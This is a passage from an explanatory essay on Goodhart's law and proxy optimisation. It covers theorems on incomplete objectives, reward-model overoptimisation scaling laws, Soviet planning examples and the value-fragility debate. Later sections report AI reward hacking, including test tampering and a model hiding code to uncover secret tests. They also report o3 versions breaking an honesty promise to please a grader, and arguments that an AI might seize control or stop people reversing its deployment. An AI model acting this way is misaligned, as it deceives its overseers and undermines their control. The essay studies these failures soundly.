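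Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem identifies the problems in which this can happen. Its condition is that, for every level of true value, the set of states that reach that level within the resource limit, ignoring the lower bounds, is *compact*. A compact set is closed and bounded, so moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or brings true value below that level. If the condition holds and an omitted feature can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level. If the condition fails, there is no such guarantee. The condition tends to hold when each further unit of a feature adds less value or, as in Neth's example, uses more of the resource.

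One of Neth's two objections to compactness as an explanation of why proxies do harm concerns the proviso about lower bounds. Neth's example satisfies the compactness condition, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) still gains. That person would lose only if beauty could fall below about −0.26. The theorem describes how bad things would get if omitted features could fall far enough, which may not be possible in a real problem.

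The other objection is that compactness rules out any limit to how bad things can get. If true value has a floor, every state within the resource limit lies above any level below that floor. Those states go on forever in the direction of less happiness and less beauty, so they do not form a bounded set. Neth shows how little this has to do with the harm by replacing x + y with

1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

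This formula always gives a number between 0 and 1 and ranks the states in the same order as before. Maximising happiness still ends at (4.25, 0) and leaves people who started at (3, 3) worse off, but compactness fails. Neth adds that unlimited values cause problems in decisions under uncertainty, which is an independent reason to doubt that value is unlimited.

### Two conditions about balance

In place of compactness, Neth proposes two conditions, one for each kind of loss.

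*Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state with the highest possible true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Fully optimising the proxy puts all the omitted features at their minimum, so it cannot end at one of these states, and the ideal proxy loss is positive.

The *Actual Balance* condition holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves things worse than before, so the actual proxy loss is positive.

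Minimal Balance holds in the happiness example from any starting state, since the best state contains plenty of beauty. Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the starting state. The best state without beauty is worth 4.25, which is worse than (3, 3) but better than (2, 2), so Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2).

Actual Balance is attractive partly because it doesn't require measuring value in units. It requires only a ranking of states, and even an incomplete ranking may be enough. But a ranking cannot show how serious a loss is. In the original example, true value falls from 6 to 4.25 for someone who starts at (3, 3). By Neth's alternative formula, it falls from 0.998 to 0.986. Things get worse by both measures, but neither condition helps to decide whether the loss is large or trivial.

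### Is the starting situation balanced?

Given the first theorem, the Actual Balance condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. By that theorem, the omitted feature ends up at its minimum, and the condition is that every state with the feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. The argument is therefore only as convincing as the case for the condition.

Neth argues that pursuing a simplified objective can leave things worse because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. It may be far from the best possible, but there are often reasons for the way things are, and people who cannot measure everything that matters should hesitate to change it radically. For example, when a university department maximises the number of papers it publishes, its research improves at first, but later the staff flood the journals with variations of the same paper. Neth allows that many more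 papers might make up for a slight drop in their significance, but if their significance fell to the minimum, no number of papers would make the department's research better than it is now.

This argument is persuasive when the omitted feature is something people already have and cannot do without. Almost anyone would prefer the New York courts as they were to a system that jailed every defendant. The argument is much less persuasive when the feature is minor. A delivery company could probably give up regular daily routes altogether and still be better off if it saved enough miles.

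The condition is also doubtful when things are already going badly. In a famine, farms that switched entirely to the highest-yielding grain would minimise the variety of food but still leave people better off, much as an algorithm that maximises happiness improves on (2, 2). Such cases may be common, because people are most likely to bring in an algorithm when they are dissatisfied with how things are.

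Actual Balance is stricter than the argument needs. It requires at least one omitted feature whose loss alone would outweigh every possible gain. But full optimisation drives all the omitted features to their minimum together, so the argument only needs their combined loss to outweigh every possible gain. This is more plausible the more features the proxy leaves out. For example, a company might manage without regular routes, but it could hardly manage if it lost safe drivers and satisfied customers too.

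More basically, an algorithm may not be able to push omitted features that far. The program that plans a van's route controls only the order of the stops, so it couldn't cut the driver's pay even if that would reduce costs. Neth accepts that a lack of control might prevent the harm but thinks it unwise to rely on this.

### Before the long run

Both of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems concern where optimisation ends up. Neth concedes that, without further assumptions about the path, the theorems don't show how quickly it gets there.

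On the path from (3, 3), happiness rises from 3 to 4.25, and true value stays above its starting level until happiness reaches 4. An algorithm that uses spare resources first could therefore make four-fifths of the possible gain on the proxy and still leave people better off than they were. They end up worse off only if it continues into the last fifth. Real algorithms often stop early, because their search is weak or because someone has limited what they may do. In experiments on over-optimisation, researchers have tried to measure where the turning point comes.

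Neth nevertheless concludes that procedures based on maximising a fixed function, including cost–benefit analysis, are often self-defeating in the long run. Decision theory advises people to maximise the expected value of some function. Neth argues that a function capturing everything they care about would be too complicated to write down, and that maximising a simpler one eventually leads them to choose badly.

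That goes too far for many ordinary uses of cost–benefit analysis. A transport ministry might use it to choose among 20 road schemes, all designed by engineers who also thought about safety. The ministry may pick the wrong scheme because the formula leaves out something important, but none of the 20 is likely to have safety at its minimum. The theorem applies to a planner who can reach any state the resources allow and who raises the score as far as possible. Neth's conclusion fits better where a government pursues one figure, such as GDP, for decades and reshapes many institutions to raise it.

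### Can a proxy be guaranteed never to mislead?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) investigates whether a proxy can be incomplete but harmless, so that raising it never lowers true value. The paper compares policies, the rules that determine what an agent does in each situation, by their expected total reward. It calls a proxy and a true reward function *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and switching to a policy that does better on the proxy never lowers the expected true reward.

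Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but any plan that scores higher on the proxy cleans at least as many rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

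The proxy could instead include every room but ignore differences in their importance. Suppose the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, and the proxy gives 1 point for each. This pair of objectives is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, the pair becomes hackable, because the proxy scores cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning the kitchen alone, even though those two rooms are worth only 2.5 points together.

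These proxies are safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it can also act at random, and the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, has an expected proxy reward of 0.5. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has an expected proxy reward of zero. The owner's expected value is 0.5 from the first robot and 1 from the second, so the proxy now ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

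Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same reward. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. So one can picture the policies as points on a map, with each reward function as a slope of constant steepness across it. If the two slopes do not rise in the same direction, a step in some directions goes up one slope and down the other. There are fewer such directions when the slopes are nearly aligned, but there are always some.

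The result still holds if one considers only policies whose reward is close to the best possible, or only policies that hardly ever act at random. It does not hold for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that for any such list whose policies do not all behave alike, and any true reward function, there is a proxy that differs from the true function in more than a trivial way and never reverses its ranking of the policies.

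Unhackability is a much more demanding standard than doing better than people do now. A proxy is hackable if it misranks even one pair of outcomes, whereas improving on the starting situation depends only on how the result compares with the start. In Neth's example, happiness alone is a misleading proxy because it ranks (4.25, 0) above (3, 3), but maximising it still improves on the starting point of (2, 2). With an unhackable proxy, a higher score than the human baseline would never mean a worse outcome, but a hackable proxy can also beat that baseline, often by a wide margin.

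The definition also doesn't depend on the size of the mistake. A proxy counts as hackable whether it wrongly prefers a delivery round that takes one second longer or one in which the driver gets hurt. But if one option beats another on the proxy by more than twice the proxy's largest possible error, it is also better on the true objective. A proxy can therefore misrank many close pairs and still be reliable about large differences. Skalse and colleagues suggest a looser definition that would count only mistakes above a certain size.

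They also admit that their definition is "arguably too strict" because it treats two kinds of mistake alike. One is a policy with a high proxy reward and a low true value, which an algorithm may well find. The other is a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true value, which it will probably never try. An example of the second is a robot solving climate change instead of washing the dishes, and missing that opportunity does not make the dishwashing worse.

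Even so, Skalse and colleagues conclude that reward functions learned from data are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". This follows if safety means a guarantee that no step will make things worse, but it doesn't show that optimising such a function will probably do harm. They themselves write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They advise only that developers use learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then check the policy before deploying it.

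### Trucks circling Moscow

The best-known stories of a proxy displacing what it was supposed to measure come from Soviet economic planning. In *Simplicity Is Worse Than Theft*, Ceberio, Kosheleva and Kreinovich try to explain why a simplified model can describe an economy well and still lead to bad plans.

Their explanation starts with a planner who divides a budget among many activities and treats them all as equally productive. Suppose there are 100 activities, which return 10 roubles per rouble on average with a standard deviation of 5. If the planner spreads the money evenly, the model's estimate of the total return will typically be off by only about 5%, because most of the differences cancel out. But the model gives the same score to every way of dividing the money, so the planner has no reason to favour the best activity, which might return more than 20 roubles per rouble, or to avoid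 the worst. Checking the model's accuracy under the existing plan would not reveal this.

The calculation mainly explains missed gains. Ceberio and colleagues' two examples are closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because in both the omitted feature competes with the proxy. In one, planners had to simplify a huge calculation, so they counted all grain together. Buckwheat yields slightly less per hectare than wheat, so the plan that produced the most grain replaced all the buckwheat with wheat. As a result, buckwheat, which many Russians like, was often hard to buy. Whether people were worse off depends on how badly they needed the extra grain.

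The other example leaves less room for doubt. Planners measured road transport in tonne-kilometres, the weight of the cargo multiplied by the distance it travels. A truck scores less if it is half empty or stuck in traffic, but the optimal plan by this measure is for fully loaded trucks to circle Moscow. For example, a truck that carries 10 tonnes to a shop 30 kilometres away and drives back empty scores 300 tonne-kilometres. If it drives the same 60 kilometres around the city fully loaded, it scores 600 and delivers nothing.

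The score omits delivery, and delivering food lowers it because an unloaded truck adds nothing to the score on its way home. Fully optimising the score therefore reduces deliveries to zero. Actual Balance is easy to accept here, since even an inefficient transport system that delivers some food is better than one that delivers none.

Ceberio and colleagues describe such cases as anecdotal evidence, so the circling trucks are better read as an illustration than as a record of a particular fleet. A milder distortion was well known in the Soviet economy, where targets in tonne-kilometres gave transport enterprises a reason to carry heavy goods long distances. An enterprise that fetched bricks from a distant factory when there was one nearby wasted fuel and drivers' time, but it still delivered the bricks, so its score was well below the highest its trucks could have reached.

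## What changes as the objective is optimised harder?

Computers get much closer to the highest possible score than Soviet transport enterprises did, and developers can get them closer still by training a larger model, training it for longer or having it choose among more candidate answers. Researchers have measured how this affects the true objective, mostly in simulations, where they can calculate both the true objective and the proxy.

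### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the true value plus some noise, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors. A school that admits pupils on one exam gets some who were lucky on the day.
- *Extremal*: the proxy's usual relation to the true value breaks down at extreme scores. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
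- *Causal*: someone raises the proxy in a way that does nothing for the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' marks has not taught them anything.
- *Adversarial*: someone with different goals responds to the proxy. In a story about colonial India, which may not be true, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

Regressional failure is another name for the optimiser's curse, and it normally only makes the true gain smaller than the gain on the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected true gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain. This fraction is the weight that Smith and Winkler's correction gives to an estimate. If true values and errors are equally spread out, the fraction is one half, so optimising harder keeps helping, at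 half the rate measured on the proxy.

Extremal failure can reverse the gain. Suppose a program learned to score answers from examples in which longer answers were always better. It may then give longer answers higher scores without limit, and a model that optimises that score will eventually write answers that are far too long. The omitted features in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model cause harm in a similar way.

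Causal failure often just wastes effort, as when someone alters pupils' marks without changing what they know. It can also do harm. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who puts windmills where a model predicts strong wind. Enough windmills in one place will slow the wind, so an extreme intervention can achieve less than a moderate one. Adversarial failure can reverse a gain, as in the story where the reward left India with more cobras than before.

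### Optimising a reward model

Developers often train a language model using a proxy called a *reward model*. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns from their choices to predict which answer they will prefer, giving each one a score. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far this can go before the answers get worse. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true ones. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons to serve as proxies.

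The researchers optimised the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. To put both methods on one scale, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new answers have moved from the original model's. The divergence is calculated by taking the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become, then averaging over the new answers. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

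In both cases the true score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With *d* for the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the true score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here *R* is the improvement over the original model, α governs the early rise, and β governs the later decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β and so a weaker decline. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

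The formulas also imply how far the peak is from the break-even point, where the true score has fallen back to its starting value. In best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/2β and the break-even point is at d = α/β, which is four times the divergence because the divergence is the square of *d*. If choosing among 100 answers gave the best results, a developer would have to choose among about 5 million before the chosen answer was no better than a random one. With reinforcement learning, the break-even point comes at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. If the formulas hold that far out, over-optimisation starts long before the model is worse than it was at first.

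Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, in which the search moves towards answers unlike any that the proxy learned from. They did not expect adversarial failure, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warn that the formulas might not hold for models that were. They also note that real people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, which their experiment leaves out because it treats the large model's preferences as the truth.

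*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in training methods that learn directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgement of the answers as the measure of true quality, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

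√min(log M, K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds log M, moving further from the original model brings no more true gain and risks over-optimisation. More data raises the limit, but very slowly. Doubling the gain takes roughly the fourth power of the data, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion.

### How often does true value fall?

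A reward model is only one kind of proxy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to Covid, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of very different sizes on each proxy and compared how the agents scored on the true reward.

As the agents grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. In one traffic simulation, the true reward depended on how long people's journeys took, and the proxy was the average speed of the cars. Small agents let a car merge from a slip road onto a motorway, which slightly slowed the others. Above a certain size, the agents stopped the merging car and left it there. Suppose nine cars are driving at 100 km/h and a tenth is waiting. The average speed of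 all ten is 90 km/h. If the tenth car merges, everyone slows to 80 km/h, so an agent scores higher on the proxy by never letting it merge.

For the other four proxies, making the agent larger did not lower the true reward. In Riverraid, for example, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. However, with one of these four proxies, which gave too little weight to smooth flying, the true reward fell when an agent trained for longer. Making an agent larger and training it for longer are both ways of optimising harder, but one can lower the true reward when the other does not.

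The kind of flaw may also matter, though nine proxies are too few to give more than weak evidence. Four of them measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these made the true reward fall as agents grew. Another four replaced one concept with another, such as journey time with speed, and three of these made the true reward fall.

Pan and colleagues chose their proxies by hand. To estimate more generally how often optimising a proxy harder lowers the true reward, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with random true rewards. They made the proxies by mixing each true reward with a second random one in varying proportions. As they optimised the proxies harder, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

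These figures describe a fall from the peak, so an agent in the 19.3% may still have ended up better off than it started. An agent that had no fall may not have come close to the best possible result. In the terms used for delivery rounds, the study measures neither the ideal nor the actual proxy loss.

### Why true value turns

Karwowski and colleagues explain the turn with the picture that underlies Skalse and colleagues' result. Policies are points on a map, and each reward function is a slope of constant steepness. The map has straight walls because no policy can do everything at once. An optimiser moves straight up the proxy's slope until it meets a wall, then follows the wall in whichever direction is still uphill.

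Suppose *x* is the distance east of the starting point and *y* the distance north. True value is x + y and the proxy is *y* alone, so the directions in which they increase fastest are 45 degrees apart. The optimiser walks north, and for the first two units true value rises as fast as the proxy. It then meets a wall that forces it two units west for each further unit north, so true value falls by one for every unit the proxy gains. If the wall ends after one unit north, true value has fallen from 2 to 1, which is still above its starting value of 0, but if the wall continues for three units north, true value ends at −1.

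True value would have kept rising if the wall had taken the optimiser only half a unit west for each unit north. This is why the same proxy can be harmful in one environment but not another, and why proxies that point in nearly the same direction as the true reward cause fewer falls in true value. Each new wall also turns the optimiser further from the proxy's direction, so a fall becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

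The picture leads to a rule for stopping early, which starts with the developer estimating the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true objective. The optimiser stops as soon as the proxy's rise per unit of distance falls below its maximum rate multiplied by the sine of that angle. For an angle of 45 degrees, the threshold is 0.71 of the maximum rate. Along the harmful wall the proxy rises at only 0.45 of the maximum rate, so the optimiser stops when it reaches the wall, with a true value of 2. Along the harmless wall the proxy rises at 0.89 of the maximum rate, so the optimiser continues.

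In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is this large because the rule guards against every true objective within the chosen angle. In the example, y − x also lies 45 degrees from the proxy, and anyone with that objective would have gained from following the wall west. Since most experiments had no fall to prevent, the rule makes sense mainly where a fall would do great harm. If the developer underestimates the angle between the proxy and the true objective, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

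### Rare but enormous errors

When developers train a language model on a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the original model. They hope that the reward model is reliable near the answers it learned from, and that the penalty keeps the language model there. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early, and it did not improve the true score at any given divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that in some cases a model can get an enormous score despite the penalty, with no gain in the true score.

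The effect of optimising harder depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the chance of the reward model overrating an answer by *t* points or more is 1/t². The original model then writes an answer that is overrated by a million points about once in a trillion times. A new policy could write such an answer once in 100,000 times and otherwise answer exactly as before. Its average score would be 10 points higher, but its divergence from the original would be only about 0.00015, so the penalty would be tiny. True value would stay the same.

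If the probability of an error larger than t fell exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the same trick would need a divergence of about 10. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers produces about as much divergence, so a penalty would discourage the trick. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit, provided there is no limit to how good an answer can be.

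When errors are heavy-tailed, regressional failure can therefore cancel the whole gain, not just reduce it by a fixed fraction. It doesn't by itself make the results worse than the original model's, despite the word "catastrophic" in the paper's title.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails by examining the scores of tens of thousands of random and model-written texts and searching for strings with unusually high scores. Most of the evidence suggested light tails. Using the best string from the search 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 points, with a divergence of more than 13. They add that real errors are probably not independent of true value, so the reassuring half of their result may not apply either. Training might also never find the policies the proof describes, and a developer can rule them out by capping the score.

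### A proxy that picks the worst answer

A proxy with only small errors can still end up favouring the worst answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The proxy is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that the reward model happens to score highly.

| Answer | Original probability | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Proxy score |
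|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Across the original model's answers, the proxy correlates strongly with quality (about 0.88) because 98% of the answers are A or B, and the proxy ranks those two correctly. But it scores C, the worst answer, highest.

Suppose the developer trains the model with a penalty of λ times the KL divergence, where a smaller λ means harder optimisation. The best policy then multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

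| λ | Share of A | Share of C | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 92% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mainly replaces B with A, and quality rises. Once B is almost gone, the only way to raise the proxy score is to replace A with C. Each of these swaps raises the proxy score by 0.02 but lowers quality by 0.5. Quality falls below its original level when λ is about 0.008. By then, the model has made 84% of the possible gain in proxy score.

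Best-of-n sampling shows the same pattern. Choosing the best of four answers gives an average quality of 0.844. With 19 answers, there is a 32% chance that at least one is C, and the average quality is lower than that of a single answer picked at random.

The correlation gives no warning because it depends on how often the model gives each answer now. Someone who checked 50 of the original model's answers would expect to see C only once. The example also shows why staying close to the original model is an imperfect safeguard. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a small change can be enough to exploit an error already near the starting point, while a large change may go in a direction where the proxy is accurate. Wahi also cites work showing that, as optimisation increases, true quality can rise steadily, fall from the start, rise and then fall, or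 fall and then recover.

### Models that respond to the grader

In Gans's example, the model needs no information about the reward model, because training makes high-scoring answers more common. Recent language models, however, often detect that they are being graded. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes four levels of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by means that fail the true objective. A model may exaggerate surface features such as length, make up reasoning to go with a guessed answer, exploit the judge's biases, or tamper with the tests. Wang and colleagues expect models to move up these levels as they become more capable.

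Reward hacking can leave true value unchanged. Wahi describes a production system that looked for defects and explained its findings, with an AI judge checking the explanations. An automatic search for better instructions raised the share of explanations the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by making the system use vocabulary the judge rewarded. The share of reported defects that were real did not change.

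*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether training makes a model more inclined to do what it thinks its grader rewards. This is hard to observe because a model that aims at a high grade and one that aims at what its developers want will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Any difference in the copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows.

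The method was applied to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
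|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also tended to side more with the grader across 14 sets of coding tasks in which it disagreed with users or developers about harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, though the strength of the trend varied between tasks. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training. In a separate test, an open model trained to cheat on tests followed the grader far more than the original model did.

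The late version was also more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. More training made its honesty depend more on the grader, which is useful if the grader is right and harmful if it is wrong. These are at least the beginnings of the adversarial failure that Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to produce. The results come from one training run of an older model, and they do not show how o3 behaved after safety training. But Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of the same tendency in newer models from several developers. For example, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to uncover a task's secret tests.

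### Will a system that beats people keep its lead?

A system can lose its lead over people while it is still better than before training. Suppose a human expert's answers in Gans's example had an average quality of 0.8. The model overtakes the expert when λ falls to about 0.15 and drops behind again at about 0.011. Its quality at that point is still above the original 0.743. The model's score rises the whole time, so a developer who watched only the score would not know that the expert was better again.

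The experiments don't suggest that true reward usually falls, since most of Karwowski and colleagues' worlds and nearly half of Pan and colleagues' proxies showed no fall. But these frequencies don't carry over to commercial systems. Developers choose proxies more carefully than a random generator does, which should make falls rarer, but their models also search far more thoroughly than an agent on a small grid, which should make falls more common.

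A developer can also continue training on a new proxy by asking people to compare the model's latest answers and training a new reward model on the results. By Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, covering the same distance *d* in *k* rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds βd log k to the final true score. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. The gain comes entirely from weakening the later decline, so the errors that limit the early rise remain.

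A modest amount of extra training will therefore probably preserve a lead, if an independent measure of quality has so far risen along with the proxy. After a lot of extra training, or a move to a much larger model, the old comparison with people is weak evidence. Pan and colleagues found sudden drops between one size of agent and the next, and the smaller agents' results gave little warning, so each new version needs its own comparison. If the model has learned to respond to graders, the comparison should also include results from real use, such as road injuries or faults that users report, because the model may do well on anything that resembles a test.

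## Would a small error in the objective be disastrous in a very powerful AI?

Testing each new version of a system against people works as long as people can withdraw a version that does badly. Some researchers expect AI to become too powerful for people to withdraw. They argue that if a very powerful system had an objective even slightly different from what people want, the result could be far worse than anything people would have done themselves. Others think a close approximation of what people want will give good enough results.

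### Why value might be fragile

The best-known statement of the worry is *Value is Fragile* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky claims that unless goals inherited in detail from human values shape the future, it "will contain almost nothing of worth". Each of the essay's examples removes one thing from an otherwise complete set of values. A mind with no equivalent of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it for ever. A mind that valued the feelings of discovery and love, but not whether they were true, would feel it had made discoveries and found the perfect lover when it had done neither. A mind that valued everything humans value except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten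 right does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

Yudkowsky thinks that more than one possible omission would be fatal on its own, but not that every omission would be. He also argues that even a very intelligent system need not see endless repetition as worthless, because the human dislike of repetition is an accident of evolution that most possible minds would not share. A system that maximises some other quantity has reason to explore until it finds a good option and then repeat the best one it has found. Understanding that people would hate the result would not give it a reason to stop.

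The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective depends on only some of an outcome's variables, an optimiser will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible, as it was for King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

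The word "often" matters because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved something similar only for omitted features that compete with the proxy for resources, and not every omitted feature does. Russell expects competition because a very capable system will try to keep itself running and to acquire computing power and materials, since these help with almost any task. Most things that people value also need resources.

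*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that a system is likely to push variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. A system that is unsure how its surroundings work has some reason to leave them alone, since a drastic change could spoil its own plans, but uncertainty can also give it a reason to take control.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, shows how. An AI that makes widgets can produce 10 by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, and 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world. If its objective is to make as many as possible, it will prefer the last option. If its objective is to make exactly 15, it seems to have no reason to do more than work efficiently. Suppose, though, that its penalty for making *v* widgets is (v − 15)². The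 expected penalty is then

variance of v + (E[v] − 15)²

In the factory that planned production under uncertain sales, no decision could change the variance. A powerful AI might be able to reduce it by building spare capacity, taking over its suppliers and removing people who could interfere. If efficient production gives 15 widgets on average with a standard deviation of 2, the expected penalty is 4, and complete control could reduce that penalty to nearly zero.

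However, the AI could gain at most 4 points by taking control. If the designers penalized seizing control by 5 points, the AI would score higher by accepting the variation. A penalty that small would not deter an AI that could gain 10⁶⁰ widgets. An AI with a limited target therefore still has some incentive to take control, but a much weaker one.

### Why a good record may not reassure

People who hold this view are not much reassured when a system has beaten humans for years, partly because its record only covers what it was able to do at the time. Suppose an assistant's objective is to get users to say in a survey that they are satisfied. While it can only answer questions, the best way to improve the survey results is to give good answers, and it may give better ones than any human adviser. If it later gains the ability to edit the results, editing them will work better still. Nobody could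 have detected this flaw from the assistant's earlier record, even though the objective was wrong from the start.

The other reason is that people may lose the ability to correct the system. When Waymo's cars drove into road works, the company could change the software in all of them. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. In his scenario, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop them from taking the work back. Counting the AI systems, almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose reversing the change.

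Either problem would be much less serious without the other. If people could always undo a system's actions, they could let it try new options and learn from the mistakes. If a system never gained new options, its record would be a good guide to its future behavior, and people would seldom need to correct it.

### Close may be close enough

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, disputes the claim that small errors in the objective are fatal. She argues that people do not all share exactly the same values. Even after long reflection they would probably disagree, and the same person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore cover a range, and leaving the future to an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to some other human.

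Around this region is a larger one, containing values that people would not share but that incentives can keep in check. Most malicious people, for instance, behave tolerably because it is in their interest. Grace accepts that this larger region probably shrinks as beings become more capable. But anyone who predicts disaster has to show that an AI's values will be far enough from ours to cause it, not just that they will be imperfect, and nobody knows how far that is.

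Grace also expects the distance to be small, because AI systems learn from examples, and more examples bring them closer to the target. For instance, they have learned extremely well what faces look like. Nearly all the faces on a website of computer-generated portraits look normal, though Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. Yudkowsky's examples all remove a whole value, which Grace compares to leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory might do that, but a program that has learned from photographs hardly ever does. Grace can't think of any values close enough to ours to come out of training that would still be an absolute disaster.

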